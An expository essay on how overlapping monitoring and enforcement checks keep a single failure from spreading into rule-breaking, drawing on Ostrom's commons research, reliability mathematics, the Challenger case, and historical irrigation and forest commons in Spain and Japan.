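# Redundancy in monitoring and enforcement, and how the failure of a single check spreads into rule-breaking

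## Ostrom's claim about overlapping checks

People who share a fishery, a pasture or an irrigation canal need rules about who may take what, and a way to enforce them. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that had managed this for centuries, mostly without a private owner or a government agency in charge. Ostrom (1990) observed in *Governing the Commons* that users in these communities monitored their guards as well as one another. Their checks overlapped, where a check is any single way of detecting violations or acting on them. She argued that this overlap kept the failure of one check from leading to widespread rule-breaking.

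Ostrom makes the argument in two sentences on page 96, near the end of a chapter made up mostly of case studies, where she explains why users monitor at all. Her wider framework now extends well beyond farming and fishing. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, uses her principles to classify collective ways of governing AI.

### Common-pool resources

A resource is a common-pool resource if keeping people out is costly, though not impossible, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. A fishing ground qualifies because it is hard to fence off and a fish caught by one boat can't be caught by another. Ostrom's other examples include groundwater basins, bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers. A weather forecast does not qualify because hearing it doesn't use it up, even though it is hard to keep people from hearing it.

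Ostrom also distinguished the resource itself (the stock) from the units people withdraw from it (the flow). A renewable resource lasts as long as average withdrawals do not exceed the average rate of replenishment.

Each user of a shared resource has a reason to take more than it can bear. The biologist Garrett Hardin popularized this point in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons", and Ostrom illustrated it with numbers. Two herders share a meadow that can feed a certain number of animals for a season. If each grazes half that number, each earns 10. If both graze as many as they like, both earn nothing. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11. Each herder therefore earns more by grazing more, whatever the other does (11 rather than 10, or 0 rather than −1), but if both do so, both earn nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Users are similarly tempted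 to skip maintenance, since a farmer who stays home on canal-cleaning day still gets the water.

Ostrom objected to the model because prisoners cannot change the rules of their prison, whereas herders often can change theirs. Herders can meet, agree on a limit and share out the grazing. Keeping an agreement is harder than making one. In a drought, a farmer may save a whole crop by stealing one turn of water, and everyone knew this when they made the agreement. Ostrom reasoned that breaking the rule brings a larger benefit (B) than complying (C), unless somebody detects the violation and imposes a sanction (S) large enough that C is greater than B − S.

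### Why a rule needs both monitoring and enforcement

That comparison covers both monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring means finding out whether people keep the rules, while enforcement means acting on what monitoring finds, by judging, stopping, repairing or punishing a violation.

The inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, which Ostrom describes from Fikret Berkes's fieldwork, shows monitoring and enforcement at their simplest. About 100 fishers work there. Each September the licensed fishers draw lots for named fishing sites, and then every boat moves one site east each day until January and one site west each day afterwards. Fishers arrive early when it is their turn at a good site, so they will catch anyone who tries to use it out of turn. This monitoring takes almost no extra effort. The wronged fisher will defend the site, by force if necessary, and the others will back him because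 they want the same protection when they have a good site. The fishers have settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

How well a penalty deters theft depends on both monitoring and enforcement. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of formal models, treats detection as a probability, so the chance of getting caught matters as well as the size of the fine. Suppose a stolen turn of water is worth 10 and the fine is 20. If guards notice half of all thefts and the court fines half of the thieves they report, a thief pays 5 on average and still gains 5. If the guards notice every theft but the court fines no one, the thief gains the full 10.

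Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, built a small game around this point. Two users choose whether to keep a rule, a Monitor chooses whether to watch them, and a Sanctioner can fine only a violator whom the Monitor has reported. Provided that the Monitor has reason enough to keep watching, both users will reliably keep the rule if (in slightly simplified notation)

*i* + p(M) × *e* + p(S) × *f* > 1 − *c*

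The right-hand side is the extra gain from breaking the rule while the other user keeps it. On the left, *i* is the pull of the user's own conscience, *e* is the weight of other people's approval and disapproval, and *f* is the fine. The two probabilities are that the Monitor watches and that the Sanctioner imposes the fine. If users expect either official to neglect the job, p(S) approaches zero and the fine stops affecting their decision. A lazy Monitor does more damage than a lazy Sanctioner, because in this game disapproval also depends on somebody noticing the violation.

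Ostrom concluded that a written threat of punishment counts as a rule only if someone has the task of watching for violations and someone has the authority to punish them.

*Enforcement*, an entry in the SESMAD research database of commons cases, lists monitoring and sanctioning as separate causes of compliance. In its account, outsiders can monitor or sanction in place of users, but monitoring cannot substitute for sanctions. A village with five kinds of watchman therefore still has no backup if its only judge is corrupt.

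### The eight design principles

Ostrom's long-lived cases were mountain commons in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest institutions were over 100 years old and the oldest over 1,000. She first looked for specific rules that the survivors had in common. In a chapter for *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009), she recalled spending weeks rereading cases and redoing statistics before she gave up and looked for something more general.

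Ostrom found eight "design principles" in robust institutions. These institutions had clear boundaries, and their rules suited local conditions and matched what users put in to what they got out. Most users had a say in changing the rules, and monitors were users or answered to them. Sanctions were graduated, which means that penalties started small and increased depending on the seriousness and context of the offence. Users could settle disputes quickly and cheaply, and governments did not challenge their right to organise. The eighth principle applied only to resources that were part of larger systems, where users organised all these activities in nested layers.

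Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" and declined to say that they were necessary for success. Later research has mostly supported them. Her 2009 chapter in Ingram and Hong reports that Michael Cox, then a graduate student, counted 33 studies that had evaluated the principles. Of these, 24 supported them moderately or strongly, four were neutral, and five were negative, one of them strongly.

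The 24 supportive studies give only indirect evidence for the claim about overlapping checks, because redundancy is an inference about how monitoring and sanctions work once they are in place, not one of Ostrom's eight design principles. A study can confirm that lasting commons have monitors without showing what happens when a monitor fails.

### The passage on page 96

Ostrom makes the claim while answering an objection from the philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster, who had argued that users would not police each other because punishing someone burdens the punisher while the benefits are spread over the whole group. Ostrom replied that users evidently did police each other, so policing must burden individuals less, or benefit them more, than theorists supposed. Some rules make watching almost effortless. A farmer waiting for his turn at the water, for example, will notice if his neighbour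 runs over time. Guards in some of the Spanish and Japanese commons kept part of the fines or other payments they collected. Users could easily dismiss a guard they found slacking.

Ostrom wrote that the system contains "some redundancy" because users tend to keep monitoring the guards as well as each other. When one mechanism fails to deter a violation, the failure "does not trigger a cascading process of rule infractions", because other mechanisms are in place.

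Watching the guards and watching each other are different safeguards, although the passage treats them as one. Users who watch the guards can repair a broken check by complaining about a lazy guard or replacing him, but this takes time, and thefts may continue meanwhile. Only watching each other is a true substitute for the guard, because it lets users catch a thief on the same night the guard misses him. The passage is also much more specific about spare monitoring than about spare enforcement, and it does not identify who would impose the fine if the usual body refused to.

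For the claim to hold, four things need to be true:

1. Every check fails some of the time.
2. People obey the rules on condition that others do.
3. A violation that nobody answers therefore leads to more violations.
4. A second check that still works breaks this chain.

The easiest part of Ostrom's claim to accept is that checks fail. She said this both of monitoring that users run themselves and of outside enforcers, who may promise to act and then not do it. Her 2005 game suggests that the failure can come from the monitor's incentives, not only from laziness. A monitor rewarded only for catching violators has less to gain as people behave better, and nothing to gain if everybody complies. In the version of the game with this kind of monitor and no fine, monitoring never eliminates violations entirely. Paying the monitor for watching, whether or not he finds a violation, can produce full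 compliance, but a flat salary that he collects even when he shirks gives him little reason to watch.

Ostrom's account relies heavily on conditional obedience because fines in her long-lived cases were rarely more than a small fraction of what a violator stood to gain. A fine smaller than the gain cannot deter a purely calculating thief, even if detection is certain. Reputation must make up some of the difference, but she also thought that users in effect promise each other to keep the rules as long as the others do, except in a dire emergency. The political scientist Margaret Levi calls this kind of obedience, which is chosen but backed by coercion, quasi-voluntary compliance. On this view, a small fine is useful mainly for the information it provides. The offender learns that people notice violations, and the monitor learns how well everybody else is behaving. That information has private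 value to the monitor, which is part of Ostrom's answer to Elster.

I expect a sceptic would question whether one unanswered violation leads to many, and *Governing the Commons* itself offers some support for that doubt.

Earlier game-theoretic models had assumed that a single violation makes everyone else cheat permanently. Ostrom rejected this as a description of real commons. She had never seen it happen, and she thought the amount of cheating people will tolerate varies with circumstances. In one Japanese village during the depression of the 1930s, nearly everybody broke the forest rules and the commons survived. But if users are that tolerant, their tolerance, rather than a second check, may explain why one failed check does not start a cascade.

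Ostrom's later statements are narrower. In 2005 she wrote that a few infractions can set off a "downward cascade" in a group that relies only on conditional cooperation and has no capacity to sanction. She had a similar worry about communities that rely on shared norms alone and then receive many newcomers who do not share them. Neither group has working enforcement, which is a more extreme situation than a village where one of several guards has fallen asleep. Her remedy was also different, since she was explaining the value of graduated sanctions and did not mention spare checks.

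A second check can stop one failure from spreading into rule-breaking only if it can do the job the first check failed to do and still works when the first does not. Users must also believe in it. A farmer who sees the guard let a theft go unpunished, and doesn't know that the neighbours have dealt with the thief, has as much reason to start stealing as if nobody had acted.

Ostrom offered this as an explanation of why certain institutions had survived, but she did not measure it. She chose the cases because they had lasted, and she said they were not a random sample. Users played a major part in monitoring in all of them, so there is no long-lived case without that feature for comparison. She did compare successes with failures on her design principles, but she did not count how often a guard or a court had failed or record what the users did next. To separate her explanation from the rival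 one, a researcher would need commons where a check had failed, some with a working substitute and some without.

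## Redundancy and single points of failure

Norman Fuqua, in a reliability textbook quoted by the website Farnam Street, defined redundancy as having more than one means of doing a task, so that all of them must fail before the system does. In enforcement, this means having more than one check that can do the same job. A check with no substitute is a single point of failure. If it stops working, violations go unseen or unanswered, even if everything else works well.

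### What counts as a spare check

A guard and a court are complements rather than spares, because neither can do the other's job. Telling a spare check from extra capacity is harder. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, tried to settle an argument among American defence planners over whether redundancy was wasteful or essential in war. They reserve the term "true redundancy" for identical units doing identical tasks where the person in charge needs only the best result. Several communication lines carrying the same order are an example, because only one copy has to arrive. The United States expanded from five armoured divisions to 16 during the Second World War, but it wanted all 16 to fight, so Blanken and Lepore call this expanded capacity.

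They make the same distinction for units that differ in kind. Germany used the output of both fighter planes and anti-aircraft guns to defend cities ("portfolio diversification"). Any one of the American bomber, submarine or land-based missile forces would have been enough to devastate the Soviet Union ("mission overlap").

Two guards who each walk half of a canal are extra capacity. If one falls asleep, his half goes unwatched. A guard and a watchful neighbour on the same stretch are closer to mission overlap, because they watch in different ways and either can report a thief.

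*Redundancy as a strategy in disaster response systems* (2017), a study of three large wildfires, describes four ways responders build in redundancy: backup, duplication, cross-functionality and cross-checking. On a canal, backup could be a deputy who takes over when the guard is ill, and duplication two guards on the same stretch every night. Cross-functionality could be a gatekeeper who also knows how to guard, and cross-checking a farmer who inspects the guard's work. The study found that each strategy has its own benefits and risks. An obvious risk of backup is that nobody sends for the deputy because nobody has noticed that the guard is asleep.

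In these terms, Ostrom's users cross-check the guards when they watch them, and duplicate the guards' work when they watch each other.

### Landau's case for duplication

American reformers have long treated overlap in government as waste, and they have had many examples to point to. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), cites a count by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The office found 82 federal programmes to ensure teacher quality and 47 for employment and job training. More than a dozen agencies shared responsibility for food safety.

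The political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He opened with an emergency landing he had been through. The rudder had malfunctioned, and the pilot later told him that he had used other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau called an airliner "a very redundant system" and thought this redundancy made it both reliable and adaptable.

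Landau took his mathematics from John von Neumann, who had shown that enough redundancy can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. Landau admitted that a completely fail-safe system might cost too much. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) quotes his answer that reliability grows geometrically while redundancy grows only arithmetically. Suppose a guard misses one theft in ten. If guards fail independently, two will both miss one theft in a hundred, and three will all miss one in a thousand. Each added guard costs one more wage and catches nine-tenths of the thefts the others miss.

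Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, also argued for redundancy, by describing what happens to organisations that cut their spares. Chrysler installed an assembly line that eliminated its stock of parts. Soon afterwards, a strike idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike, because they had no parts left to work with.

Even so, existing overlap isn't necessarily useful. Doran argues that Congress seldom weighs the merits of redundancy. Its committees have overlapping jurisdictions, and each defends its territory by creating and keeping its own programmes. Programmes created this way may only partly back each other up. The earned-income tax credit, for example, can't help somebody out of work whose food stamps fail to arrive, because it is for people with earnings. Yet defenders of redundancy cite these two programmes as an example, since both relieve poverty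 and should succeed or fail independently.

Blanken and Lepore describe how the US Air Force and the Army each developed a medium-range missile in the 1950s, and one general thought the two "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". They attribute this duplication to the services' desire to expand. Even a spare that could do the job may not be worth its cost.

### Bendor's test on buses and trains

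The political scientist Jonathan Bendor tested Landau's argument on city transit in *Parallel Systems* (1985). An earlier version, a volume of *Redundancy in Public Transit*, reports three case studies.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, a bus agency and a rail agency ran overlapping services. The bus agency had two long strikes, while the rail agency had mechanical trouble and labour disputes. The two organisations were almost completely independent, so failures at one did not impair the other. The combined service was more reliable than either agency alone, as Landau would have predicted.

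Washington, D.C. fits Bendor's argument less well. A single agency ran both buses and trains there, and its service was more reliable than he had expected, largely because the technical design was conservative. This suggests that reliable components can partly make up for a lack of redundancy. However, Bendor also found that managers preoccupied with finishing the railway had neglected the old buses for years. He found no clear evidence that the merger itself saved money. Dropping bus routes that ran parallel to the railway did save several million dollars a year, but those routes were the best placed to carry passengers when the trains stopped.

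His remaining case was transit planning in Minneapolis-St. Paul, where two regional agencies promoted rival designs. The rivalry gave the state legislature a real choice and time to think about it, but also made the planning too personal.

Three cities are a small sample, and none of these agencies was catching or punishing anyone. But the Bay Area result has had some later tests, which add a condition that also matters for enforcement. When the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake closed the Bay Bridge, commuters could switch to the rail agency BART's tunnel under the bay, which ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy* describes as having huge and underused capacity. BART's ridership rose to about 400,000 a day.

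BART carried 400,000 riders on an ordinary weekday by 2013, according to SPUR's *What the BART Strike Means for the Regional Transit Agenda* (2013). Caltrain, a commuter railway, had grown from about 3,500 passengers in the morning peak in 1989 to more than 10,000, and was full. When BART's workers went on strike that July, buses completed 99% of their scheduled runs, but coaches were packed and queues were unusually long, METRO Magazine's *AC Transit carries thousands of extra riders during BART strike* (2013) reported. Over 24 years, ordinary traffic had used up much of the spare room. Similarly, a second court can serve as a backup only while it has time to hear the cases that the first one neglects.

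### Watchers in parallel, offices in series

Checks are in parallel if any one of them is enough, and in series if the job needs all of them. Reliability course notes from the University of Houston-Clear Lake label the series arrangement the worst case and the parallel arrangement the best. For independent checks, the calculation is short:

- In parallel, multiply the chances that each check fails, then subtract the result from 1.
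- In series, multiply the chances that each check works.

Most enforcement combines checks in parallel with checks in series. Suppose a canal village has three watchers, each of whom independently sees a given theft with probability 0.4. All three miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so at least one sees it with probability 0.784. The watchers report to one office, which acts on half of the thefts reported to it. The watchers are in parallel, but as a group they are in series with the office, so the village punishes 0.784 × 0.5 = 0.392 of all thefts.

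Suppose, as before, that a stolen turn of water is worth 10 and the fine is 20. Theft becomes unprofitable once the chance of a fine exceeds 0.5. At 0.392, a thief expects to pay 7.84 in fines, leaving an expected net gain of 2.16.

The village might respond by hiring four more watchers. The seven watchers together see 97.2% of thefts, but the office still ignores half of what they report. The village therefore punishes 48.6% of thefts, and stealing is still slightly profitable. Twenty watchers would not change this, because one office that acts on half of its reports can never punish more than half of all thefts.

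Suppose the village instead keeps its three watchers and opens a second office. Both offices receive every report, each independently acts on half of them, and a thief pays only one fine even if both act. At least one office acts on 75% of reports, so the village punishes 0.784 × 0.75 = 0.588 of thefts. A thief now expects to pay 11.76 for water worth 10. The second office raises the share of thefts punished by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for four more watchers, and only the office raises the expected fine above the value of the water.

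The second office has this effect only because either office can fine a thief alone. If the two offices divided the canal between them and each still acted on half of its reports, the village would punish 39.2% of thefts, as before. Dividing the work adds capacity, which helps only if the first office was ignoring reports because it had too many. If both offices had to approve every fine, the rate would fall by half, to 0.784 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 19.6%.

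These figures assume that each check fails independently. Checks that share a weakness give less protection than the figures imply, and the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that adding safeguards can even make a system less safe.

### Removing one link at a time

An analyst can find a single point of failure by taking away each link in turn and working out what is left. Engineers have a formal version called Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis, which Landau and Chisholm recommended for public organisations. The analyst lists every way each component can fail, then traces each failure's effect on the whole system.

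Each figure below is the share of thefts punished in the village. Theft is profitable whenever that share is under 50%.

| Village | Everything works | One watcher lost | One office lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 watchers, 1 office | 39.2% | 32.0% | 0% |
| 7 watchers, 1 office | 48.6% | 47.7% | 0% |
| 3 watchers, 2 offices | 58.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| 3 watchers, 3 offices | 68.6% | 56.0% | 58.8% |

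A lone office is a single point of failure whether the village has three watchers or seven. With two offices, no single failure stops punishment completely, but losing any one watcher or either office takes the punishment rate back below 50%, which is too low to deter theft. Whether the two-office system has a single point of failure therefore depends on whether failure means no punishment at all or too little to deter theft. To keep theft unprofitable after any single failure, the village needs at least three watchers and three offices.

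The test also works only for links that somebody has thought to list. It might miss that all the watchers hand their reports to one clerk, or that both offices rely on the same man to collect fines. Fault tree analysis, another engineering method, helps because it starts with the bad outcome and works backwards. If a thief has kept his water and paid nothing, then either nobody saw him, somebody saw him but didn't report it, the report got lost, neither office acted, or he refused to pay and nobody made him. The method also accounts for combinations of failures, such as a watcher being sick in the same week that a judge is absent.

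Landau and Chisholm wanted independent experts to do this work, since people who run an organisation have reasons not to look for its weaknesses. They also cited von Neumann's advice to make errors conspicuous and to isolate faulty parts quickly. This advice is especially important for redundant checks. If one of two offices quietly stops acting, enforcement appears to continue because some thieves still pay fines, but the village is back to punishing 39.2% of thefts and has no backup if the other office fails.

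### The innocent farmer

The analysis so far covers only missed thefts, but watchers also accuse people who have done nothing wrong. If any one accusation is enough, adding watchers raises the chance of a false accusation just as it raises the chance of catching a thief. Suppose each watcher independently has a 2% chance of wrongly accusing an honest farmer. With three watchers, the chance that at least one accuses him is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. With seven, it is about 13.2%.

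Even a 5.9% rate of false accusations is high if most people are honest. If farmers steal 20 of the 1,000 turns of water in a season, the three watchers will report about 16 of the thefts, but they will also accuse somebody innocent on about 58 of the 980 honest turns.

A good office dismisses most false accusations. Suppose each office wrongly fines one in ten of the innocent people brought before it. With one office, the village issues about 8 deserved fines and 6 undeserved ones in a season. With two offices, either of which can fine, it issues about 12 deserved fines and 11 undeserved ones. The second office still deters theft, because an honest farmer's expected fine is only about 0.22 per turn, compared with 11.76 for a thief. But if it deters all theft, every remaining fine will fall on an innocent person.

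The village could instead require two of the three watchers to agree before it accuses anyone. False accusations would then fall to about 0.1% of honest turns, but the watchers would report only 35% of thefts, fewer than one watcher reports alone.

### Heimann and the Challenger launch

Landau wrote mainly about keeping a system working when its parts fail. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, the political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann (1993) built on Landau's work to develop a broader theory that covers both type I and type II errors. In statistics, a type I error is rejecting a true assumption, and a type II error is keeping a false one. Heimann applied the theory to NASA's behaviour before and after it lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew in 1986.

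NASA can err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by grounding a safe one. Suppose three reviewers inspect each shuttle, and each independently gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If any reviewer can stop the launch, an unsafe shuttle flies only when all three miss the fault, which happens one time in a thousand. But NASA grounds a safe shuttle 27.1% of the time, because one mistaken objection is enough. If any one reviewer can approve the launch, NASA grounds a safe shuttle only one time in a thousand but launches an unsafe one 27.1% of the time.

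The reviewers are equally good in both cases, and only the rule for combining their answers differs. Giving three reviewers a veto provides redundant protection against an unsafe shuttle launch, but makes each reviewer a single point of failure for a safe one. Redundant protection is also the best argument for requiring two village offices to agree on every fine. More thieves go free, but if each office independently fines one in ten innocent people by mistake, the two together will wrongly fine only one in a hundred.

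Landau and Chisholm recount that on the eve of Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, asked for a postponement. They were worried about the O-rings, the seals whose failure destroyed the shuttle. NASA's Administrator for Space Flight made the final decision without knowing about their warning.

When a warning must pass through several managers, they are in series, so any one of them can stop it. If four managers in a row each pass on bad news 80% of the time, it reaches the top only 41% of the time. Adding engineers cannot raise that figure if all their warnings go into the same message. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the loss of another shuttle in 2003, likewise found that organisational barriers had kept critical safety information from getting through.

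The remedy for a weak chain of messengers is a second route for information to reach the top. Landau and Chisholm say that NASA had one during the Apollo moon programme of the 1960s, when a special unit outside the normal chain of command independently reviewed every critical decision, including launches. They also say that President Franklin Roosevelt checked official channels against unofficial ones and gave his agencies overlapping jurisdictions, so that no single source controlled what he heard.

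Landau and Chisholm argue that NASA cut testing and parallel development for the shuttle to save money, and that this led to the Challenger disaster. But their paper is a polemic against efficiency, and three Apollo astronauts died in a fire on the ground in 1967, when most of the safeguards they admire were in place. They blame the fire on a negligent contractor and credit NASA with admitting its error and correcting it quickly. NASA's leadership and political position also changed between the two programmes, so we can't tell from the comparison how much safety the extra checks had provided.

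## How long-lived commons layered their checks

The irrigated plain around Valencia, on the east coast of Spain, is Ostrom's most detailed example of overlapping checks. Little rain falls there, and the river Turia floods in some years and shrinks in others. No large dam regulated its flow until 1951. Canals carry its water to about 16,000 hectares, and more than 80% of the farms are smaller than one hectare. Ostrom's account in *Governing the Commons* draws on the historian Thomas Glick's work on the medieval canals and Maass and Anderson's work on the modern ones.

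### Who watches whom in Valencia

Water is usually scarce enough that the farmers along a side canal take turns, opening their gates in order from the top of the canal to the bottom. Each can take as much as his crops need, for as long as he likes, provided he doesn't waste any. A farmer whose gate is still closed when the water arrives has to wait for the next round.

These rules make the next farmer in line the first check. He can't know exactly when his turn will come, because that depends on the flow and on how much the farmers ahead of him take. He therefore works close to the canal, where he will notice anybody who takes water out of turn or wastes it. In Murcia and Orihuela, two similar systems farther south, each farmer gets a fixed period of time instead, so the next in line can also catch a neighbour who runs over his time.

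The second check is the ditch-riders, guards who patrol the canals. A waiting farmer can watch them too, and has reason to because he helps pay their wages. Every two or three years, the landowners on each canal elect a farmer, called the syndic, to run it and supervise the ditch-riders. The syndic settles disputes over water on the spot, imposes fines and, in a severe shortage, decides who irrigates when. He can lose his job if the ditch-riders share out the water unfairly.

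The syndic answers to two other bodies. An executive committee, with delegates from each main part of the canal, advises him between elections and decides when to close the canal for maintenance. Every Thursday, the syndics of the different canals sit outside the cathedral as a water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas. A farmer can bring a complaint there against a neighbour, a ditch-rider or a syndic, while other farmers look on.

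Medieval landowners also appointed a governing board and had inspectors. Esquilache Martí and Guinot Rodríguez (2014), in *La gestió tècnica de la irrigació en les hortes històriques valencianes*, found six inspectors on the Mislata canal in 1415 and eleven on the Favara canal in 1446, one for each settlement or district. Each inspector was a farmer who paid no canal dues while he served. In return, he checked how the canal master, who ran the canal from day to day, treated the inspector's section.

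At Alzira, south of Valencia, the king himself appointed the canal master. In 1273 he gave the townspeople the right to post a man on the canal, at their own expense, to check whether the canal master was doing his job well.

### Which jobs have a backup

A case can begin with a ditch-rider's report or a farmer's complaint. According to *Operation*, the Tribunal de las Aguas' own description of the court, the canal guard summons the accused for the following Thursday, then presents the case himself or introduces the private accuser.

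In *The Oral and Efficient Process before the Thousand-Year-Old the Valencian Water Tribunal*, the legal scholar Fairén Guillén describes an earlier step that the public doesn't see. The syndic of the canal concerned looks into the complaint, and it goes to trial if it appears to involve a breach of the rules. He can close the case if the two sides have settled and nobody else has an interest in it, or if the offender pays for the damage immediately.

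This syndic takes no part in the decision at the trial. If the accused comes from a canal on one bank of the river, syndics from the other bank propose the verdict. Nobody can appeal, because according to Fairén Guillén the crops would be useless by the time a higher court ruled. The syndic of the accused's canal then carries out the sentence.

| Job | Who normally does it | Who could do it instead |
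|---|---|---|
| Noticing a theft | Next farmer in line | Ditch-rider |
| Making the accusation | Ditch-rider | Wronged farmer |
| Preparing the case for trial | Syndic of that canal | No obvious substitute |
| Judging the case | Syndics of the other canals | No obvious substitute |
| Carrying out the sentence | Syndic of that canal | No obvious substitute |

Any one of the watchers can report an offence, but after the accusation every step has to work for the offender to be punished. The syndic is the weakest point because he handles two of those steps. To protect a friend, he can try to settle the case quietly before trial or neglect to collect the fine afterwards. He can also fine farmers himself for some offences, which adds a second route to punishment, but that route depends on him too.

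The court is less fragile than it appears in the table. Several syndics vote on each case, so a thief can't secure the verdict by bribing one of them. They also vote in whispers. Fairén Guillén, who often sat beside them over 25 years, says he never managed to hear them.

In Valencia, the other syndics can try a bad syndic in the water court, and the landowners can vote him out. Neither remedy provides anyone to do his job in the meantime, and the next election may be two or three years away.

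Medieval canal masters had some outside help when an offender refused to pay a fine. In 1282, the canal master of Quart fined Ramon Sagrassa, a draper who owned a vineyard there. When Sagrassa didn't pay, the canal master seized 12 ells of Lombard cloth from him, and a broker sold it to cover the fine. Esquilache Martí and Guinot Rodríguez found the case in the records of the city's magistrate, which suggests that the canal master could call on the city's authority as well as his own.

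### Castellón's fine books

Castellón, farther up the coast, had a similar irrigation system, and its books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486. Officials imposed 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second, more than one a day. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest.

The farmers' share is the closest Ostrom's evidence comes to measuring the effect of a second check. If guards had been the only people able to make accusations, about 150 offences a year would have gone unpunished unless a guard had also noticed them. But guards may never have been likely to report some of these offences. More than half of all fines were for harm to other people, such as flooding a road or a field, and the owner of a flooded field will complain whether or not a guard was nearby. To that extent, farmers were doing a different job from the guards rather than backing them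 up.

Farmers also had personal motives for accusing each other. In 1486 one quarrelsome man accused others of theft five times and was himself accused 13 times. Ten of these 18 incidents were between members of two families. Glick considered such feuds very rare, and two-thirds of the people fined in a year appear in the book only once.

About 42% of the fines, or roughly 200 a year, were for trying to get water illegally. Ostrom compared this with the number of chances to steal. If each of Castellón's roughly 1,000 households had one chance in every two-week rotation, there were about 25,000 chances a year, so there was one recorded theft for every 125 chances.

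The largest gap in this estimate is unrecorded theft. Ostrom accepted that guards missed some thefts, but argued that compliance would still be remarkable at four times the recorded number, which would be 800 thefts, or 3.2% of the chances to steal. She is probably right that most farmers waited their turn most of the time. But we can't use the same figures to judge how well the checks worked, because very different detection rates could have produced them.

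If thefts split the same way as other offences, guards reported 133 of the 200 and farmers reported the other 67, which the guards had missed.

| | 250 thefts in all | 800 thefts in all |
|---|---|---|
| Share the guards caught | 53% | 17% |
| Share of the rest that farmers caught | 57% | 10% |
| Thefts nobody reported | 50 | 600 |

The fine book would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a historian would need to know how often a guard and a farmer had seen the same theft. If guards and farmers watched independently, farmers would also have seen about 76 of the 133 thefts that guards saw in the first case, but only about 13 in the second.

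The number of chances to steal is also uncertain. A farmer has little reason to steal water in a wet fortnight, so thefts were probably concentrated in dry ones. If all 200 happened during the four driest rotations of the year, the rate in those weeks was 5%, more than six times the yearly average. Thefts also went unrecorded when the thief bribed a guard or settled privately with his neighbour.

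Ostrom took the similar totals, 43 years apart, as a sign of stability. Esquilache Martí and Guinot Rodríguez report that Castellón's town council, which ran the canal, began choosing the canal master by lot in 1472, between the two surviving books. The pattern of fines seems to have outlasted this change in how the town picked its main enforcer, which makes the stability more impressive. But two years are a small sample, and neither book records a time when the guards stopped working.

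### Patrols on the Japanese mountains

Ostrom's Japanese cases come from Margaret McKean's research on three villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka. Their residents shared mountain land that supplied timber, thatch, animal fodder and firewood. The village headman usually announced the day people could begin gathering each product. The mountain was mostly closed at other times, so a patrol could tell that anyone found there was breaking the rules without counting trees or weighing grass.

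Most villages hired "detectives" who patrolled the commons every day on horseback, in pairs. Some villages gave this job to young men, for whom it was a great honour. In others, all eligible men took turns. One village had no detectives and let anybody report a violation, which Ostrom compares to a citizen's arrest.

Penalties were graduated. For an occasional violation, a detective would quietly demand cash and sake, which he could keep. The offender also lost what he had gathered, his tools and his horse, and had to pay the village to get the tools and horse back. In the worst cases, villagers could shun the offender or banish him.

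A detective could therefore punish a minor offender on the spot, without a court. This left one fewer step that could fail, but it made the detective's honesty more important, since a fine of sake that he drinks himself is hard to distinguish from a bribe. Riding in pairs gave each detective a witness. Where the men took turns patrolling, an offender whom a detective let off one month might be on patrol the next, and the other villagers would learn from experience how much a patrol could see.

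People broke the rules most often just before opening day, when they were impatient to start. Some broke them because they thought the headman had made a mistake. A former detective in Hirano told McKean that he had once found 30 people on the closed mountain, including the heads of some leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetables and believed they would lose the crop if they waited for the official date. The village still fined them publicly, but it acknowledged that they had a point by asking for a donation to the school instead of the usual sake.

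### Why anyone bothers to watch

People often watched each other while doing other work, as the Valencian farmer did while waiting by the canal. In one Japanese village, each household sent one adult to cut winter fodder, and everybody waited for the temple bell before starting. The cutters in each group then lined up at one end of their zone and moved forward in step, partly because swinging large sickles in all directions was dangerous. Later they tied the grass into equal bundles, divided it into one pile per household and drew lots for the piles. A villager could hardly take extra grass without the whole line noticing, and cutting faster did not earn him a larger share.

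This kind of watching takes little effort but leaves gaps. A farmer whose turn is days away has no reason to be at the canal, and a thief can choose a stretch where nobody is waiting. The ditch-riders therefore matter even where farmers are vigilant.

People whose main job was to watch needed some other reward. In Castellón, the accuser received a third of each fine and the head of the canal received the rest. The reward for any one case was small. The kingdom's thirteenth-century laws set a penalty of 60 *sous* (720 pennies) for stealing water, but Glick found that fines in Castellón were a few pennies at most. Ostrom thought the low fines kept guards from antagonising farmers who usually obeyed. A guard also gained status from catching an offender.

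Some canal masters had more money at stake. Many towns and canals auctioned the post to whoever would run the canal for the lowest dues. The winner collected the dues, paid for cleaning and repairs, and kept what was left, plus his share of the fines. This gave him a reason to catch thieves, but also to skimp on maintenance and punish harmless mistakes.

Landowners guarded against failures by the canal master in several ways. They could make him pledge his own property in case he failed in his duties. At Vila-real, a canal master who cheated when sharing out the water owed 60 *sous*, the same penalty as a thief. Under a royal grant of 1250, a canal master in Valencia who had emptied a canal to clean it could not let the water back in until the city's councillors had approved his work.

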